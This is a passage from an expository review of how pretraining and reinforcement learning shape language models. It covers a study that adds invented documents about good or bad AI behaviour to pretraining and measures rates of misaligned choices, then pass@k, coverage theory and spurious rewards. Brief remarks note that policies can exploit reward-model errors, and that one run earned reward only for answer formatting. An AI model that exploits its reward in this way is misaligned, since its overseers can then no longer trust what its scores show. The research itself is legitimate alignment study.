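| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Invented documents about bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Invented documents about good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so 45% is little tendency either way, and the rise to 51% is hard to interpret. The fall to 9% is a much clearer effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions.

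The researchers then gave all four models the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one whose pretraining included text about good AI behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model whose pretraining included text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that tuning may correct a behaviour more easily if the base model has learned to represent it clearly. This would also fit the poor results of filtering in *Safety Pretraining*.

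The invented documents were still effective when added only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many tokens. The misalignment rate after tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Adding them lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The study trained each model only once, and it tested models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. The safety examples in the tuning data dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than the kinds of choice in the test, so better-targeted tuning might have narrowed the gap. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

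Other evidence on how long such effects last is divided. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Tice and colleagues cite, reports that tuned models tend to revert to behaviour from pretraining when training continues, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and those pretrained on more data. If so, good behaviour learned in pretraining might also be hard to remove. But in *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, fine-tuning on only safe pictures made every model produce more unsafe images, including those pretrained on filtered data. In one comparison the rate rose by about 9 percentage points. Language models may behave differently, but the result suggests that the protection from filtering pretraining data may not be permanent.

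Filtering pretraining data has worked better for removing knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models still resisted attempts to restore the capability after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject. This fits OpenAI's original claim, since tuning has difficulty bringing out knowledge that pretraining never supplied. It also helps explain why developers work on both pretraining and tuning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining text, then training a separate model on safety with SFT and reinforcement learning and merging what it learned into the final model.

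## 2025 to 2026: experiments on how far the base model limits reinforcement learning

From 2025, researchers tested more directly whether reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities that its base model lacks. They mostly used mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. In most of these experiments, the policy improved on tasks it already solved occasionally but did not learn tasks it never solved. But some small models learned to combine skills in ways they had almost never managed before, and partial credit helped where all-or-nothing rewards did not.

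### Why researchers used answers they can check

Human preferences are poorly suited to testing how far the base model limits reinforcement learning. Labellers can say which of two frog stories is better, but there is no agreed standard for a successful story, so nobody can count how often the base model would have succeeded. The reward model also makes errors, which a policy can exploit. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Apart from the source of the reward, training works much as it does in RLHF.

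In preference tuning, as in RLVR, a policy learns only from answers it samples. But a reward model can score one bad answer above another, which gives the policy a direction to improve in before it has written a good one. A right-or-wrong reward would give both answers 0. The base model may therefore limit RLVR more strictly than it limits RLHF.

### Counting successes with pass@k

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over all the problems in a test. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then for that problem

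$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test with probability 0.01. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is about 92%. If tuning raises the probability to 0.9 on half of the problems and lowers it to 0 on the rest, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The base model overtakes the tuned one at 69 samples. The tuned model is still better for a single answer, although it can no longer solve half of the problems.

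In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are right. They then estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no right answer. If one of four samples is right, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

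Lucky guesses can inflate the measure. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Programming problems are less prone to this, because a guessed program rarely passes all its tests.

Pass@k also indicates how much a policy can learn from a problem. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If each answer has a 0.01 probability of being correct, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

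### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B to versions tuned with GRPO. The tuned models did better with a few samples, but the base models often overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples.

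In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty. The table shows its results during training, in percent, on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
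| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Training beyond that mainly improved results on the training problems and lowered pass@256 further, though the loss was much smaller than in the worked example. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose from 96.2% before training to 97.2% after 150 steps.

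The tuned models solved few problems that their starting models could not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, while a tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one range of programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

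Reduced variety explains part of the drop at high $k$. Sampling from the tuned model at a higher temperature, to match the base model's entropy, improved its pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. Training with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 as training without a penalty, but a much lower pass@128.

By contrast, a 7B model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every $k$ tested. The network could therefore learn more mathematics, but reinforcement learning on its own attempts did not teach it the additional material.

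Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the reasoning ability of current RLVR models. This has to be a practical bound, because a language model would eventually write any solution given enough samples. They left open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish a limit for the models of late 2026.

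Preference tuning shows a similar pattern in at least one case, WebGPT, where reinforcement learning improved single answers but added almost nothing to best-of-64. But human preferences provide no equivalent of the 23 solved problems, so it is hard to tell whether RLHF also makes some good answers unreachable.

### Starting at different points in pretraining

Yue and colleagues used finished base models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints at intervals and then ran GRPO from each one.

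Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the policy had seen no worked solutions during tuning. The earliest results are less reliable because some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed, and the reported results come from the successful ones. In one failed run, the policy earned reward on held-out problems only for formatting its answers correctly.

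On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The researchers tried two remedies, a larger model and more pretraining. A 4B model pretrained on the same text performed better both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it than the 1B model did. Pretraining the 1B model on another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, increased the gain substantially. Some of this extra text was solutions to problems in the style of the test, so the experiment is better evidence that closely matched pretraining data helps than that more data in general does.

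This experiment separates two benefits of a better base model that the early RLHF experiments could not separate. A larger model can start from a higher level, as in Anthropic's roughly parallel reward curves for policies of different sizes, or it can gain more from the same training. Here the extra parameters only raised the starting level, while the extra mathematics increased the gain from training. The comparison covers two model sizes and one subject.

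Bansal and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing found by Yue and colleagues is largely a side effect of SFT. However, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and in some cases the base model overtook the tuned one only after hundreds of samples. In the worked example above, the tuned model still leads at 32 samples, 50% to 28%, so a higher pass@32 does not rule out a lower pass@256.

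SFT also lowered average scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. This difference does not carry over reliably to preference rewards. In InstructGPT, plain PPO reduced several scores more than SFT had.

### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Checkpoints differ in many ways at once. To isolate one difference, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed how likely models were to produce the film quotation "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". They fine-tuned one version of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to make it almost impossible. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only outputs that contained the exact quotation. The table shows how often each model produced it before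 and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Made more likely | Unchanged | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The starting probability mattered more than model size. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, learned nothing without help because it never produced the quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it about once in 28 attempts at the start and eventually learned it almost perfectly.

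The researchers then gave partial credit, based on how many single-character edits would turn the output into the quotation. With this reward, the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. But for the version that already produced the quotation fairly often, the outputs ended up less exact than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses earned almost as much as exact matches.

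When the experiment was repeated on a single AIME problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the all-or-nothing reward raised the model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. Rewarding five intermediate steps, which another language model checked, raised it to 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model, but the AIME result does not quite show this. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so partial credit mainly made an existing ability reliable. The version trained to avoid the right answer was a harder test. With partial credit it learned many of the intermediate steps, but its success rate stayed at 0%. The researchers also designed the five steps for this one problem, and few real tasks come with such a detailed guide.

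The film quotation is the more useful comparison for RLHF, because a reward model's score, like the reward based on edits, can rise gradually as answers improve. This can lead a policy to answers it rarely wrote at first, but it can also lead the policy to stop at something that merely resembles a good answer.

### What the theory proves

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a base model needs for best-of-n to work. Let $\pi$ be a distribution of good answers and $\hat\pi$ the base model. Their measure is

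$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of good answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, averaged over prompts. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage. Suppose a model makes a fifth of the good answers 500 times too rare and gets the rest about right. Then $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.2 and $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is 0. Chen and colleagues prove that low values are both sufficient and, in general, necessary for best-of-n to succeed with about $N$ samples.

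The pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage, because it depends on an average, while coverage depends on the rare answers. The two are linked by the bound

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\hat\pi)}{\log N - 1}.$$

At a KL divergence of 2 nats and $N = 1{,}000$, at most 34% of good answers can be that rare. But the divergence for a whole answer usually grows with its length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 50 nats, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. In experiments on a graph problem, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best starting point.

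The main theorem explains why pretraining works better than this bound suggests. As the training data grows, next-token training improves coverage at a rate that does not directly depend on the length of the answers. Giving an answer in the data very low probability raises the training loss so much that a model that fits the data well cannot do this for many answers.

The proof assumes the model can represent the data distribution exactly. The wider argument also assumes that the pretraining data contains good answers to the task and that the prompts come from the same distribution before and after pretraining. The guarantee covers best-of-n with right-or-wrong rewards, and Chen and colleagues say the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning are still unknown. With a learned reward, good coverage would make good answers available, but the reward model could still select bad ones.

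In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study reinforcement learning in a simplified model. Only the last layer is trained, each prompt has exactly one correct answer of $N$ tokens, and there are $k$ possible tokens at each position. They also assume that some setting of the weights scores every correct token above the alternatives by a margin of at least $\gamma$.

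If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least $\alpha$, a version of policy gradient can reduce the error on such prompts to $\varepsilon$ with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks of an answer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $\alpha = 0.01$, the first term in the brackets is 100. For a model that chooses at random among 10 tokens at each of 20 positions, it is $10^{20}$.

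The barrier appears when the error over all prompts must be low. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 on 90% of prompts and $10^{-20}$ on the rest. Reducing the error to about 10% is feasible, but reducing it to 5% could take on the order of $10^{20}$ checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same base model and only right-or-wrong rewards for complete answers can do much better.

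Checking the answer after every token removes the exponential growth. The policy can then find the first correct token, keep it and look for the second, so the number of attempts grows with $N \times k$ instead of $k^N$, or 200 instead of $10^{20}$ in the example. In a simulation with 32 clusters of prompts, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four of them. The policy improved on those four with rewards for each token, but never with rewards for complete answers.

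These are worst-case results for a model much simpler than a real one. A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, and a real network can learn something from easy problems that helps with hard ones. The theorems also don't cover the graded scores of a reward model, which could give a policy partial guidance without checking every token.

### New combinations of old skills

A base model might be able to perform every step of a solution but never put the steps together. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the model samples a complete solution and how well it performs each step by itself. If complete solutions are fairly common, reinforcement learning should make them reliable. If the model can perform the steps but rarely combines them, it may need examples of combinations first. If it can't perform one of the steps, it may need to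 learn that step first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Together, in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models learned both operations separately, and some versions were then trained on 100 or 300 examples of combinations. GRPO rewarded only fully correct solutions to problems with two to four operations. The table shows success rates on held-out problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

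| Model | Examples of combinations | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
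| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |

All nine versions performed each of the two operations almost perfectly in isolation, but the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning until examples had made complete solutions possible. After that, reinforcement learning often raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so it did more than make already accessible solutions reliable.

Gemma without examples solved none of the held-out problems in 64 attempts, but reached 48% after reinforcement learning. Qu later checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning a procedure that also worked on other problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a task even when the model's pass@64 on the test is zero.

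Success on complete solutions predicted the gains fairly well, but scores on separate steps added little to the prediction. Some versions that had never practised the second operation by itself improved after seeing 300 combinations, although they failed at that operation when tested on it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing steps separately improves the prediction.

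Stronger evidence for new skills comes from an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), which Qu's design follows. They first trained models on separate functions, such as $f$ and $g$, and withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. According to Qu, reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill transferred to new settings. Both sets of experiments used artificial tasks, so they show that reinforcement learning can build on skills from earlier training, but not how often it does so in ordinary mathematics or conversation.

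The evidence on longer training is mixed. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling up to step 450. Bansal and colleagues trained until performance stopped improving and still found a higher pass@32 when they started directly from a base checkpoint. The studies used different models and different values of $k$, and neither tested training at a scale close to that of a leading laboratory.

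### When random rewards help

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models such as Qwen2.5-Math gained substantially. Other model families did not show the same gains. Similarly, in the dispute over translation, a constant reward had raised BLEU almost as much as a real one.

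*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three spurious rewards. The first gives each answer 1 or 0 at random, the second rewards wrong answers and penalizes right ones, and the third rewards the model's most common answer on problems where that answer is wrong. The paper attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that spurious rewards can activate memorized answers, and it traces the effect to particular layers of the network.

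Another explanation is the cap in PPO and GRPO. A random reward, like a constant one, should have no effect on average, but the cap can change this. With a cap of 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which is more than any probability can reach, so the cap limits only how far the token's probability can fall. This could favour tokens that are already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that random rewards with a cap mainly change the policy's entropy and provide no useful information about the answers.

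Clay and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. When they trained a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model from a different family, on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only 2 or 3 points.

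These explanations are compatible. Random rewards can make a model favour what it already tends to write, which helps if that is usually right, whether because the model can solve the problem or because it has memorised the answer. A higher score after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, especially if the experiment covers only one model family. Preference tuning needs a similar check, such as shuffling the human labels before training the reward model. If the policy still improved, people's preferences could not have been the cause.
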